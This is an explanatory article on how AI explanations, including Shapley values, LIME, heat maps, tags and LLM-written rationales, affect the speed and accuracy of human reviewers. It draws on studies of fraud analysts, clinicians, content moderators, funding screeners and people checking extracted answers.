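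Suppose a simpler version of the bank's model looks at only three things: whether the phone is new, whether the payee is new and whether the amount is unusually large. All three are true of the flagged transfer, which scores 0.92. These are the invented average scores:

| Factors fixed at this transfer's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Phone | 0.14 |
| Payee | 0.08 |
| Amount | 0.08 |
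| Phone and payee | 0.50 |
| Phone and amount | 0.38 |
| Payee and amount | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.92 |

If the software adds the phone first, the average rises from 0.02 to 0.14, a change of 0.12. If it adds the phone last, the average rises from 0.20 to 0.92, a change of 0.72. Three factors have six possible orders:

| Order of adding | Phone | Payee | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, payee, amount | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
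| Phone, amount, payee | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Payee, phone, amount | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Payee, amount, phone | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Amount, phone, payee | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Amount, payee, phone | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.40** | **0.28** | **0.22** |

Every row adds up to 0.90 because each order starts at 0.02 and ends at 0.92. The averages therefore also add up to 0.90, and adding them to the starting 0.02 gives the transfer's score of 0.92 (0.02 + 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.22).

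These numbers depend on the starting point, or baseline. Suppose the bank compares the transfer only with transfers that come from new phones but are otherwise typical for the bank. The baseline becomes 0.14, the payee gets 0.45 and the amount gets 0.33. The phone, previously the largest factor, gets nothing because every transfer in the comparison comes from a new phone. The model and the transfer haven't changed, and both lists are correct. The first explains why the transfer scored higher than an average transfer, and the second explains why it scored higher than an average transfer from a new phone.

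Correlated factors cause another problem. Suppose the bank's data has two columns that always agree, "new phone" and "new device number", and a model uses only the first. A new phone raises this model's average score from 0.02 to 0.14. To calculate *v*(*S*), software has to fill in values for the factors outside *S*. If it draws each value at random from other transfers, the phone column gets the whole 0.12 increase, but the software has to score impossible transfers in which a new phone has an old device number. If it draws only from transfers that match the fixed values, every combination is realistic, but each column gets 0.06, even though the model never uses the second.

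LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", makes thousands of altered copies of a case, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results, such as score ≈ *a* + *b*₁ · phone + *b*₂ · payee + *b*₃ · amount. Copies that closely resemble the original count most. The *b* values are the explanation, and they describe how the model behaves for cases like this one. Unlike Shapley values, they don't have to add up to the gap between the score and its average. The copies are random, so a second run can produce a different list of factors.

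In an image, the factors are pixels or small patches. Some programs cover one patch at a time and measure how far the prediction falls. Faster methods use the model's internal calculations. SmoothGrad calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the prediction and averages the results over several noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM uses one of the model's later layers to make a coarse map of the regions that raised the prediction, then stretches the map over the original image. A red patch on the lower left lung shows that this area influenced the prediction, but not which feature of the area mattered.

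### An online retailer's payments

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested attributions on real payments to an online retailer. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, a Portuguese company that makes fraud detection software. Three professional fraud analysts who already used the system reviewed 1,300 payments for which the retailer's model gave uncertain predictions.

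The analysts first reviewed 200 payments with only the customer and payment data, then another 200 with the model's fraud score as well. For the remaining 900, they also saw the six most influential factors, colored red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. SHAP, LIME and a program called TreeInterpreter each produced the lists for 300 payments. TreeInterpreter works on models built from decision trees. It follows a payment through the yes-or-no questions in each tree and credits every change in the average score to the factor in that question.

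The model gave a score but no verdict, so the analysts were looking for fraud rather than for wrong AI outputs. With the data alone, they took 59.5 seconds per payment and were right 62% of the time. With the score, they took 44.6 seconds and were right 51% of the time, which is about chance because the researchers chose a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent. With explanations, they took 43 to 50 seconds and were right 57% to 60% of the time, depending on the explanation method.

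On these figures, explanations restored much of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score, and preserved most of the time saving. The analysts' sensitivity, calculated from the shares of frauds and legitimate payments they blocked, was about 0.6 with data alone, 0.2 with the score and 0.5 to 0.7 with explanations. But no explanation method changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount compared with the score alone. The drop in accuracy when analysts saw the score was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08).

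Jesus and colleagues also compared the lists that the three programs produced for the same payments. SHAP and TreeInterpreter agreed on 53% of the factors, SHAP and LIME on 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter on 23.5%. Two analysts could therefore get quite different reasons for the same score if their software used different methods. LIME's lists varied little between payments. They drew on 34 of the 111 available factors, and one factor appeared in almost 90% of the lists. The analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster, possibly because they kept seeing the same reasons.

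### The same retailer at its real fraud rate

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment because they thought the first design differed too much from the analysts' real work. Four of the researchers had worked on the first study, and the same three analysts reviewed payments they had not seen before. The team made several changes:

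- 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work, and not 50%.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague as well as approve or block it.
- The main measure of good decisions was money, not accuracy.
- Each condition had 500 payments.
- Two new conditions used dummy explanations. One listed factors chosen at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's time stamp.

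The team measured how much of the retailer's possible revenue was lost through wrong decisions. They assumed that approving a legitimate payment of $100 was worth $400, because customers return. Missing a $100 fraud cost $300, which covered the lost goods, card fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a legitimate $100 payment cost $80, made up of a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 of later business. So:

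share of revenue lost = (3 × value of approved frauds + 0.8 × value of blocked legitimate payments) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

The table compares the two experiments.

| What the analysts saw | Seconds, 50% fraud | Accuracy, 50% fraud | Seconds, 15% fraud | Accuracy, 15% fraud | Revenue lost, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 59.5 | 62.0% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 44.6 | 51.0% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 8.9% |
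| Data, score and SHAP | 45.7 | 59.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 43.0 | 56.5% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 50.3 | 58.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 11.6% |
| Data, score and random factors | – | – | 56.3 | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant factors | – | – | 62.2 | 81.2% | 9.7% |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Explanations slowed them down again, and the slowdown was statistically significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. No explanation method significantly changed accuracy or the revenue lost, and the genuine explanations did no better than the dummy ones.

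The score raised accuracy by almost six percentage points but had no significant effect on revenue. Analysts who saw it blocked fewer legitimate payments, but each of those mistakes costs little, and they caught about the same share of frauds. Approving every payment would have been correct 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if frauds and legitimate payments were similar in size, it would have lost about 13% of the revenue, more than the analysts lost.

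The times in the second experiment include ten minutes for each payment that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. With the score, analysts passed on 2.2% of payments instead of 5.9%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Their own handling time fell by about six seconds. With SHAP's explanations, they took 16 seconds longer per payment than with the score alone, or more than four hours longer per 1,000 payments. About ten of the 16 seconds were their own handling time.

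It is also unclear whether explanations made the analysts miss more fraud. They caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the genuine explanations, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But the analysts also blocked significantly fewer payments with SHAP and LIME, which suggests that these lists made them more lenient.

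The explanations made the analysts more confident. Analysts said they were sure of their decisions for 24% of payments with the score alone and for 27% to 36% with genuine explanations. They rated the dummy explanations much lower for quality, so they could tell sensible factors from nonsense, but their decisions were about equally good with either. A company that surveyed its analysts would probably conclude that the explanations were working.

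The score saved time in both experiments, but their accuracy results differed, which the artificial fraud rate in the first may partly explain. Analysts in that experiment approved about three quarters or more of the payments in every condition. Someone who blocks only a fifth of payments when half are fraudulent can be right at most 70% of the time, even if every payment they block is fraudulent.

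The sample was small, although these three analysts were the only ones the company had for this work. They also went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the time they saved with the score. Practice does not explain why they slowed down when explanations appeared, but novelty might, since they were slowest with SHAP, the first type of explanation they saw. At least some of them checked the listed values against the payment data, which they might not have had time to do on an ordinary working day.

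### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

In a randomised experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians notice when a model relies on something it shouldn't. According to Malcom and Smith's article for the university's medical centre, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause of each patient's acute respiratory failure.

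According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, participants saw the first two of the nine cases without AI, the next six with an AI model's predictions and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw heat maps over the chest X-rays.

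Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. That 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from heat maps lowering accuracy by about three points to raising it by about seven, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

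As a rough estimate from these figures, clinicians without heat maps would lose as much as they gained from the AI if about 20% of its predictions came from biased models. With heat maps, the break-even point would be about 33%. It is uncertain how much of this improvement came from the heat maps, and a hospital would not know what percentage of its own predictions were biased.

The heat maps did mark irrelevant areas. According to Malcom and Smith, some highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, a sign of age, not pneumonia. To spot the error, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, connect them with age and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. Jabbour said clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. Ribs also overlap the lungs on an X-ray, so a bright patch on a rib could look like one on diseased lung.

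Smaller studies of heat maps and similar explanations also found little benefit. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians used photographs of faces to identify rare genetic syndromes, and those who saw explanations did not improve more than those who saw only the AI's predictions.

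### Reading times in clinical studies

Studies that time clinicians often compare working with AI to working without it, which shows whether the prediction saves time but not whether the explanation does. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with AI, and readers found 97% of aneurysms, up from 88%. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median time fell from six seconds to three without a significant change in diagnostic accuracy. *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* describes a timed study of spinal X-rays that included heat maps, but readers saw them together with the AI's answer, so the design can't separate their effects.

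*Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) compared how three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI marks on suspected lesions. The marks show the AI's answer rather than its reasons, but they direct the eyes much as a heat map does. With the marks, the radiologists looked at real lesions up to a second sooner but took roughly one to five seconds longer per image.

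The three radiologists responded very differently to false marks. One followed the AI in almost 95% of all cases. When the display marked a lesion that wasn't there, that radiologist's accuracy fell from 58% without the marks to 17% with them. The other two stayed above 80%. Few images had false marks, but the results suggest the same display can help one reviewer and mislead another.

*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) reports a large time saving from a different kind of explanation, the model's full written reasoning. Radiologists who had it wrote reports on abnormal X-rays in about 2.5 minutes, compared with 5.5 minutes without AI. With only a list of suspected abnormalities, they said they saved hardly any time, because they still had to find and describe each one. The written reasoning gave them locations to check and wording for the report. The model's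 developers ran the test, and the radiologists' first conclusions often matched the AI's, so the results are little guide to how many of the AI's errors radiologists would miss.

Together, these studies support the finding from the fraud experiments that an AI's answer can save time, but they don't show that heat maps save any additional time.

### Nurses looking at reasons instead of the roster

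*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of what people stop looking at when they get an explanation. The 16 participants worked at a German hospital. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers who planned shifts, and four were registered nurses.

The software searched for changes to a roster that would reduce a penalty for overstaffing, understaffing and broken working-time rules. It then suggested six changes, such as giving a nurse a day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once with explanations and once without. Each explanation was a single line naming the part of the penalty that the change reduced most, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Though much simpler than a list of Shapley values, it also showed the main factor behind the output.

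With explanations, participants spent a larger share of their viewing time on the suggestions (a median of 23.7%, up from 18.8%) and a smaller share on the roster (63.5%, down from 71.2%). Average viewing time for the suggestions, rule violations and roster combined was about 163 seconds without explanations and 162 with them. Participants accepted an average of 4.44 suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them, and their confidence did not change significantly either.

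Rollwagen and colleagues think that reading the reasons partly replaced checking the roster, and that participants took the reasons as reassurance instead of evaluating them. The eye movements fit this interpretation, but the study did not measure whether participants' decisions were right. If the reasons were sound, looking less at the roster might have been sensible. Sixteen people are also too few to rule out a moderate effect on acceptance, and three of them did not notice the explanations. Most of the participants' comments about the explanations were positive, even though the explanations had no measurable effect on their decisions.

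### From influential factors to a correct verdict

Software calculates an attribution, the list of factors behind a prediction, from the model and the case's inputs, so the list adds no new facts about the customer. To find out whether a thief made a transfer, the analyst may need information the model didn't have, such as what the customer says when called.

The list of factors can suggest where to start, but this saves time only if the analyst would otherwise have started somewhere less useful. Experienced analysts probably already know that a new phone can be a sign of fraud, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the retailer's model relied on much the same signals as its analysts. The model was also unsure about every payment the analysts saw, so even an accurate explanation could only show why the score was inconclusive.

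The numbers are also easy to misread. The phone's Shapley value of 0.40 is an average, so it doesn't give the effect of removing the phone from this transfer. If the analyst confirms that the new phone belongs to the customer and subtracts 0.40 from the score of 0.92, the result is 0.52, which still looks suspicious. But in the invented model, a transfer with a new payee and a large amount scores only 0.20 on average when the phone varies as usual. To find the effect on this transfer, the analyst would have to run the model again with the corrected information.

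In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons raised a related complaint about heat maps. One said "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others noticed that the maps highlighted obvious structures more than the neighbouring areas where a cut is most dangerous. Displaying the AI's uncertainty would address the first complaint, but people can misread that too. In another part of the nurse-scheduling study, a shaded band around each forecast showed the forecast's uncertainty. Participants asked to name the most uncertain days often chose those where the band was highest instead of widest. Their average confidence in their decisions was 3.9 out of 7 with the band and 5.0 without it.

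In interviews after the second fraud experiment, the analysts asked for explanations they could easily check against other parts of the payment data, much as Fok and Weld recommend. They also wanted to know whether the listed factors matched their team's past decisions and how accurate the explanations had been on earlier payments. One analyst wanted all the important information in one window to avoid scrolling, which a company could provide without any attribution.

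## Content moderation and funding applications: explanations in high-volume queues

Content moderators have even less time than fraud analysts, often under 20 seconds per post, but the post usually contains most of what they need. People who screen funding applications have dozens of pages to read and a few minutes to decide. In both jobs, an explanation can point the reviewer to particular words or figures, or argue for a decision.

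### Tagging the words that break a rule

Social media companies' software removes posts that it rates as very likely to break the rules. Trained moderators judge less certain cases, posts that users report, and appeals. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested whether explanations made 25 professional moderators at Snapchat faster.

The study compared two kinds of explanation, using the post "immigrants are parasites" as an example. In the generic kind, a model sorts the post into one of the platform's rule categories, and software prints the text of that rule, which is the same for every post in the category. Here, the rule might ban comparing people to insects because of a protected characteristic, such as religion or ethnic origin.

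A structured explanation marks words in the post and links them to parts of the rule. "Immigrants" is tagged "target" and "protected characteristic", and "are parasites" is tagged "dehumanising comparison". A post breaks the rule only if it has all the required parts, so the moderator can check the verdict by reading the marked words.

To produce these tags, a model has to pick the right rule and then find the words that match each part of it. The best published model scored only about 53% on F1, a measure that penalises missing and extra tags. The researchers therefore used tags that people had written for a public collection of posts, and planted errors in some of them. The experiment shows what a very good tagging system, better than the software of the time, could do for moderators.

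Each moderator judged 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with the generic kind and 800 with the structured kind, in varying order. In each set of 800, 640 posts broke the rules and had correct explanations, 80 broke the rules but had wrong explanations, and 80 were harmless but had explanations that made them look like violations. One harmless post, for instance, repeats an insult against women to reject it. The researchers deleted the original tag that marked the rejection.

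Without explanations, the moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post. Structured explanations cut this by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, so a moderator could review about 214 posts an hour instead of 198. Generic explanations changed the time by only 0.02 seconds, well within the margin of error.

The effect on speed varied a lot between moderators. With structured explanations, nine became significantly faster, 13 did not change and three became slower. The three who became slower had all seen the tags in their first round, when they were probably still getting used to posts unlike those on their own platform. With generic explanations, five moderators became faster and seven became slower.

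Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. The 80 harmless posts matter most, because a moderator who clears one has caught a wrong output. The moderators made about 2,000 judgments of harmless posts in each condition, so a drop of more than three or four percentage points would probably have shown up in the results. The tags therefore saved time with no measurable loss of accuracy, unlike the lists of factors that fraud analysts saw.

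The accuracy figures are imperfect because crowd workers wrote the answer key, while platforms normally treat their professional moderators as the authority. Some of the answers counted as moderators' mistakes may have been better judgments than the key. The results could also be quite different with a model that got half its tags wrong. Some moderators complained about the errors even though the explanations were correct for 80% of posts.

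In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 25 moderators preferred the structured explanations. Fifteen said they had used them consistently. Two said the same of the generic explanations, which most moderators read only when in doubt. Experienced moderators already know the rules and gain little from rereading them. Some moderators said they still had to read the whole post for context, which limits how much time any tag can save.

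### Intent labels for untrained moderators

*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) tested similar labels with people who did not know the rules by heart. Its 100 participants, recruited on Clickworker, a website for small online jobs, each judged about 63 posts. GPT-4o tagged a set of training posts, and a smaller model trained on them produced the labels for new posts.

Some participants saw intent labels, which mark words that express, for example, a threat or an insult. Others saw group labels, which mark mentions of a social group, or the model's confidence that the post was hate speech. The researchers also made a random version of each. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the accuracy and times they reported.

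| What participants saw | Accuracy | Seconds per post | Wrong decisions per 1,000 posts | Hours per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 67% | 27.0 | 330 | 7.5 |
| Intent labels | 79% | 33.3 | 210 | 9.3 |
| Random intent labels | 66% | 38.3 | 340 | 10.6 |
| Group labels | 68% | 34.1 | 320 | 9.5 |
| Random group labels | 64% | 39.5 | 360 | 11.0 |
| Model's confidence | 71% | 31.8 | 290 | 8.8 |
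| Random confidence | 67% | 33.7 | 330 | 9.4 |

Crowd workers with intent labels were much more accurate but slower, whereas the Snapchat moderators became faster and stayed equally accurate. The most likely reason is that the labels taught the crowd workers what to look for, while the moderators already knew from their training and only had to find it. Crowd workers with intent labels were also more accurate than the model, which was right 70% of the time.

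Whether intent labels made review more efficient depends on the measure. People made about 85 correct decisions an hour with the labels and 89 without, so a platform that counted only correct decisions per hour would drop the labels. But they also made about 23 wrong decisions an hour with the labels and 44 without. If people have to review every post in a queue, the labels would prevent 120 wrong decisions per 1,000 posts but add about an hour and three quarters of work.

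Highlighting alone does not help, since the random labels slowed people down by more than 11 seconds per post without improving accuracy. The fraud analysts, by contrast, decided about equally well with genuine and dummy factors. This difference may arise because whether a post is hateful depends largely on its words, so a good label marks the evidence itself, while a factor behind a fraud score does not. Group labels probably helped so little because harmless posts also mention social groups.

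The benefit may be smaller in real use. Five senior moderators chose the posts, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed, which could have removed many ambiguous or badly labelled posts. Carvallo and colleagues also report only overall accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the labels helped people recognise hate speech, approve harmless posts or both.

### Health projects and a 200-word case for rejection

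MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, funds start-ups that work on social problems. Its staff reject about half of the applications before outside judges read the rest, but the programme now receives more applications than the staff have time to screen. In 2024, researchers worked with the programme on a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 proposals, randomly chosen from 531 entries to a competition on access to health care.

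The screeners in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, were 72 MIT Solve staff members, reviewers and other affiliates, and 156 students or recent graduates. They had to answer five questions about each proposal. Regular screeners considered three of these objective: whether the project had at least a prototype, whether it addressed the competition's topic and whether it used technology. They considered the other two subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

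GPT-4 was given each application one question at a time, along with examples of past decisions. For each question, it generated step-by-step reasoning, a rationale of about 200 words and then a percentage for how likely the proposal was to pass. Software recommended rejection if any of the five percentages was below 75. The researchers call this threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it because the organisers wanted to reject more than half of the entries. The threshold resulted in 20 recommendations to pass and 28 to reject.

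Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, the verdict alone, or the verdict with its rationale. Together they made 3,002 decisions. The table shows how often their decisions matched the AI's, including when they could not see its recommendation.

| Proposals | No recommendation | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
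| AI recommended rejecting on objective grounds | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| AI recommended rejecting on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Agreement rose by 21 percentage points, and the verdict alone accounts for 19 of them. Adding a rationale made a clear difference only when the AI recommended rejection on subjective grounds, where it raised agreement by another 12 points. The effect was about the same for experts and students.

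A rationale about an objective question is easier to check. If GPT-4 wrote that a project had no prototype, the screener could look for one in the application. Mouse-click records from three of the four sessions fit this account, since screeners with rationales who clicked more were more likely to overrule rejections on objective grounds. But the clicks don't prove that careful reading exposed mistakes, because screeners who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to find support for their view.

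The experiment can't show whether rationales save time, because a clock on the screen counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal. Decision times did not differ between the conditions. Even screeners in the "no recommendation" condition could open an AI-generated summary of the application.

### From "advantage" to "paradox"

Since writing *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, the researchers have become more sceptical about rationales. The paper already warned that people could accept them uncritically. But it also presented them as a possible basis for dialogue, in which disagreement with the AI would prompt screeners to think again, and it recommended training people to question the AI's rationales.

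Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) use the same 228 people, 48 proposals and 3,002 decisions in their later paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, so it does not add a second experiment. They now conclude that explanations meant to strengthen people's judgment made them rely on the AI more. They also found evidence that rationales may lead screeners to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

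A news article by Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, covers the newest version. It reports that rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly goes against a wrong recommendation. People with rationales rejected substantially more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. The researchers think that persuasive text took the place of independent checking, much as Rollwagen and colleagues concluded when ward managers looked at the reasons more and the roster less. (Wright calls all 228 screeners experienced, although most were students.)

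The versions differ on how good the decisions were. In a supplementary analysis for the first paper, screeners who saw only the verdict chose better proposals than both other groups. In the 2025 paper, both AI groups did better than people without recommendations. In the newest version, according to Wright, the verdict alone improved decisions but the verdict with a rationale did not. Screeners did not do better with a rationale than with the verdict alone in any version.

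Decisions on funding applications are hard to check because nobody will find out how a rejected health project would have done with MIT Solve's money. With payments, it usually becomes clear whether there was fraud. The first paper used ratings from outside judges. According to the consultancy Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the newest version uses the verdicts of four experts. A wrongly rejected proposal is therefore one that these experts would have advanced, and experts can also be biased towards familiar ideas.

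The finding about unconventional proposals is especially uncertain because it depends on someone's judgment of which proposals are unconventional and which have high potential, and because the AI recommended rejecting only 28 in total. About 21 people judged each proposal under each condition, which gives a good estimate of how people reacted to those particular proposals but a much poorer one of how they would react to unconventional proposals in general.

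The extra rejections could save the outside judges work, but MIT Solve could save them the same amount by telling screeners to be stricter. Without recommendations, screeners passed 68% of the proposals, although the organisers wanted to reject more than half. They passed 62% when shown the verdict and 57% when shown the rationale as well. If the 48 proposals are typical of the 531 entries, the judges would have to read about 361, 329 or 303 of them. Okoone reports that rationales also led people to pass fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected. We would expect screeners to pass fewer bad proposals and reject more good ones if they had become stricter without getting better at telling the two apart.

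### Matching forms to invoices in Portugal

Other funding decisions depend on facts already in the file. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes software for a Portuguese programme that repays households for improvements such as new windows and solar panels. The programme received about 80,000 applications with an average of 11 documents each, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items for each application.

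GPT-4o reads the documents and extracts details such as the buyer's name and the invoice total. The software then compares each detail with what the applicant entered in the form. If they match, it marks the item "No Verification Needed". If the invoice total is €1,254 in one and €1,323 in the other, it shows both figures and marks the item "Manual Check". The reviewer can see where the mismatch is and open the invoice to find out which figure is right.

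Marques and colleagues evaluated about 7,000 of these checks from 200 applications, or 35 per application. On average, 76% needed no human intervention, which would leave a reviewer with about eight per application. The 76% includes checks where the software made a mistake that a reviewer could see at once, such as a misplaced digit. They also report that 88% of outputs were accurate. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because every correct check should count towards the 76%. Averaging over different sections of the application may explain some of the gap.

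Reviewers could skip 76% of the checks, but their productivity rose by only about 20% after the software arrived. The skipped checks are probably the quick ones, such as comparing two identical names, while contradictory documents can take much longer to resolve. Reviewers also had other work that the software did not do. The 20% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control group. The reviewers had already started on the applications when the software arrived, so some of the gain could come from practice.

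Experienced reviewers often found the software very useful and estimated that it saved them up to 40% of their time. Others did not understand how to use it or lost confidence in it after seeing errors, though most of these were minor mistakes or false alarms.

The evaluation provides little evidence about errors that reviewers missed. Marques and colleagues report that the software rarely overlooked a real discrepancy in the test, but they did not plant errors in live applications and count how many got past the reviewers. At 35 checks each, 80,000 applications produce 2.8 million checks. If the software wrongly cleared one in 1,000 of these, it would mark about 2,800 discrepancies as not needing review. Reviewers without the software would miss some discrepancies too, but nobody measured how many.

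The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which Marques and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes. Reviewers may have made fewer mistakes that hurt applicants, but appeals would also fall if they let through more errors in applicants' favor, since a household that receives money it wasn't entitled to has no reason to appeal.

The same team built a second system, which uses GPT-4o to summarise applications of more than 50 pages from companies seeking money to expand abroad. Reviewers estimated that it could make their work up to 30% faster. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the AI's summaries and the reviewers' own was 0.77 when reviewers worked without the system and 0.99 when they had it, though the second figure comes from only 11 applications. Marques and colleagues see this as a gain in consistency. But similarity would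 also rise if reviewers copied the AI's text without checking it, and the comparison can't distinguish that from careful approval.

### Pointing and arguing

None of these studies compared explanations that point something out with explanations that argue for a verdict in the same queue. The tasks, the reviewers and the quality of the AI all differed, so the better results for tags and flags might have other causes. A tag such as "dehumanising comparison" also argues for a verdict to some extent. The best evidence that it matters whether reviewers can check an explanation comes from within the MIT Solve experiment. The same people read the same kind of rationale, and it swayed them more on questions they could not settle by looking in the application.

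Tags and flags also have risks. A reviewer who accepts a bad argument for rejection makes an error of commission, but tags and flags are more likely to cause errors of omission, because reviewers can also take them as a sign of where they don't need to look. The moderators had to read past the highlighted insult to notice that the writer was rejecting it, and nothing prompted the Portuguese reviewers to open an invoice that the software had wrongly cleared.

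MIT Solve could test the difference on its objective questions, such as whether a prototype exists, by showing one group of screeners the 200-word rationale and another group only the relevant sentences from the application. But no sentence in the application would settle whether a proposal is good enough.

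## Checking machine-written answers against source documents

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, made almost the same comparison that MIT Solve could make, but with a different task. They gave each person either a whole short article, a few passages from it or a written rationale, and had them check answers that a language model had extracted from the article. Medical researchers do this kind of checking when they compile tables of results from published studies, and lawyers do it when they pull facts from the documents in a case. Most of the questions can be answered from the source, so a careful reader should rarely be wrong. But careful reading takes time, which the model is meant to save.

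### The article, three passages or a rationale

The articles came from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, and each described efforts to protect a threatened animal. One was about the capercaillie, a large grouse found in Scotland. GPT-OSS:20B, a language model that OpenAI lets anyone download, filled in five fields for each article: the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

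One of the researchers checked the 15 answers and found them all correct. The team also ran the model again, told it to give plausible but incorrect answers, and edited these to match the correct ones in format and detail. The wrong answer about the capercaillie study gave its location as Alberta, Canada.

The team recruited 162 Americans on Prolific. Each judged 15 answers, of which about 30% were wrong, and had one of three aids:

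- the full article as a PDF, which they could search
- the three paragraphs of the article that best matched the answer
- a rationale from GPT-OSS:20B, which had the article and the answer in front of it and an instruction to "justify why this answer is appropriate"

People with passages or rationales could not open the article.

Software chose the paragraphs with BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s to rank texts by the words they share with a query. Here the query consisted of the name of the field and the model's answer. In a common version of the formula, a paragraph's score is:

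score = Σ *w* · *m* · (*k* + 1) / (*m* + *k* · (1 − *b* + *b* · *s*))

*w* = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

The sum covers every word in the query. *m* is how many times the word occurs in the paragraph, and *s* is the paragraph's length divided by the average length. *N* is the number of paragraphs in the article, and *n* is how many of them contain the word. *k* and *b* are settings, often 1.2 and 0.75.

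The weight *w* makes rare words count more. Suppose an article has 20 paragraphs, and "capercaillie" occurs in 15 of them and "carrion" in two. The weights are then 0.30 and 2.13, so containing "carrion" adds about seven times as much to a paragraph's score. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In a paragraph of average length, a word that occurs once adds its weight, a word that occurs twice adds 1.38 times its weight, and a word never adds more than 2.2 times its weight, however often it occurs. In a paragraph twice as long as average, a single mention adds only 0.71 times the weight, because a longer paragraph is more likely to contain any given word by chance.

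BM25 matches words rather than meanings, so a search for "unmanned aerial vehicles" will not find a paragraph that only mentions drones. It also does not check whether the answer is right. The capercaillie article presumably mentions neither Alberta nor Canada, so a search for the wrong location would rank paragraphs mostly on words like "location" and "study". The reader would see three paragraphs that don't mention Alberta and have good reason to doubt the answer. But a reader could also find no support for a correct answer if the model had worded it differently from the article.

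### Equal catches per hour, unequal misses

The first three columns of figures below come from Irons and colleagues. The last three are derived from them and are approximate.

| Aid | Seconds per judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Error detection rate | False rejection rate | Errors caught per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 17 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 26 |
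| Rationale | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% | 17 |

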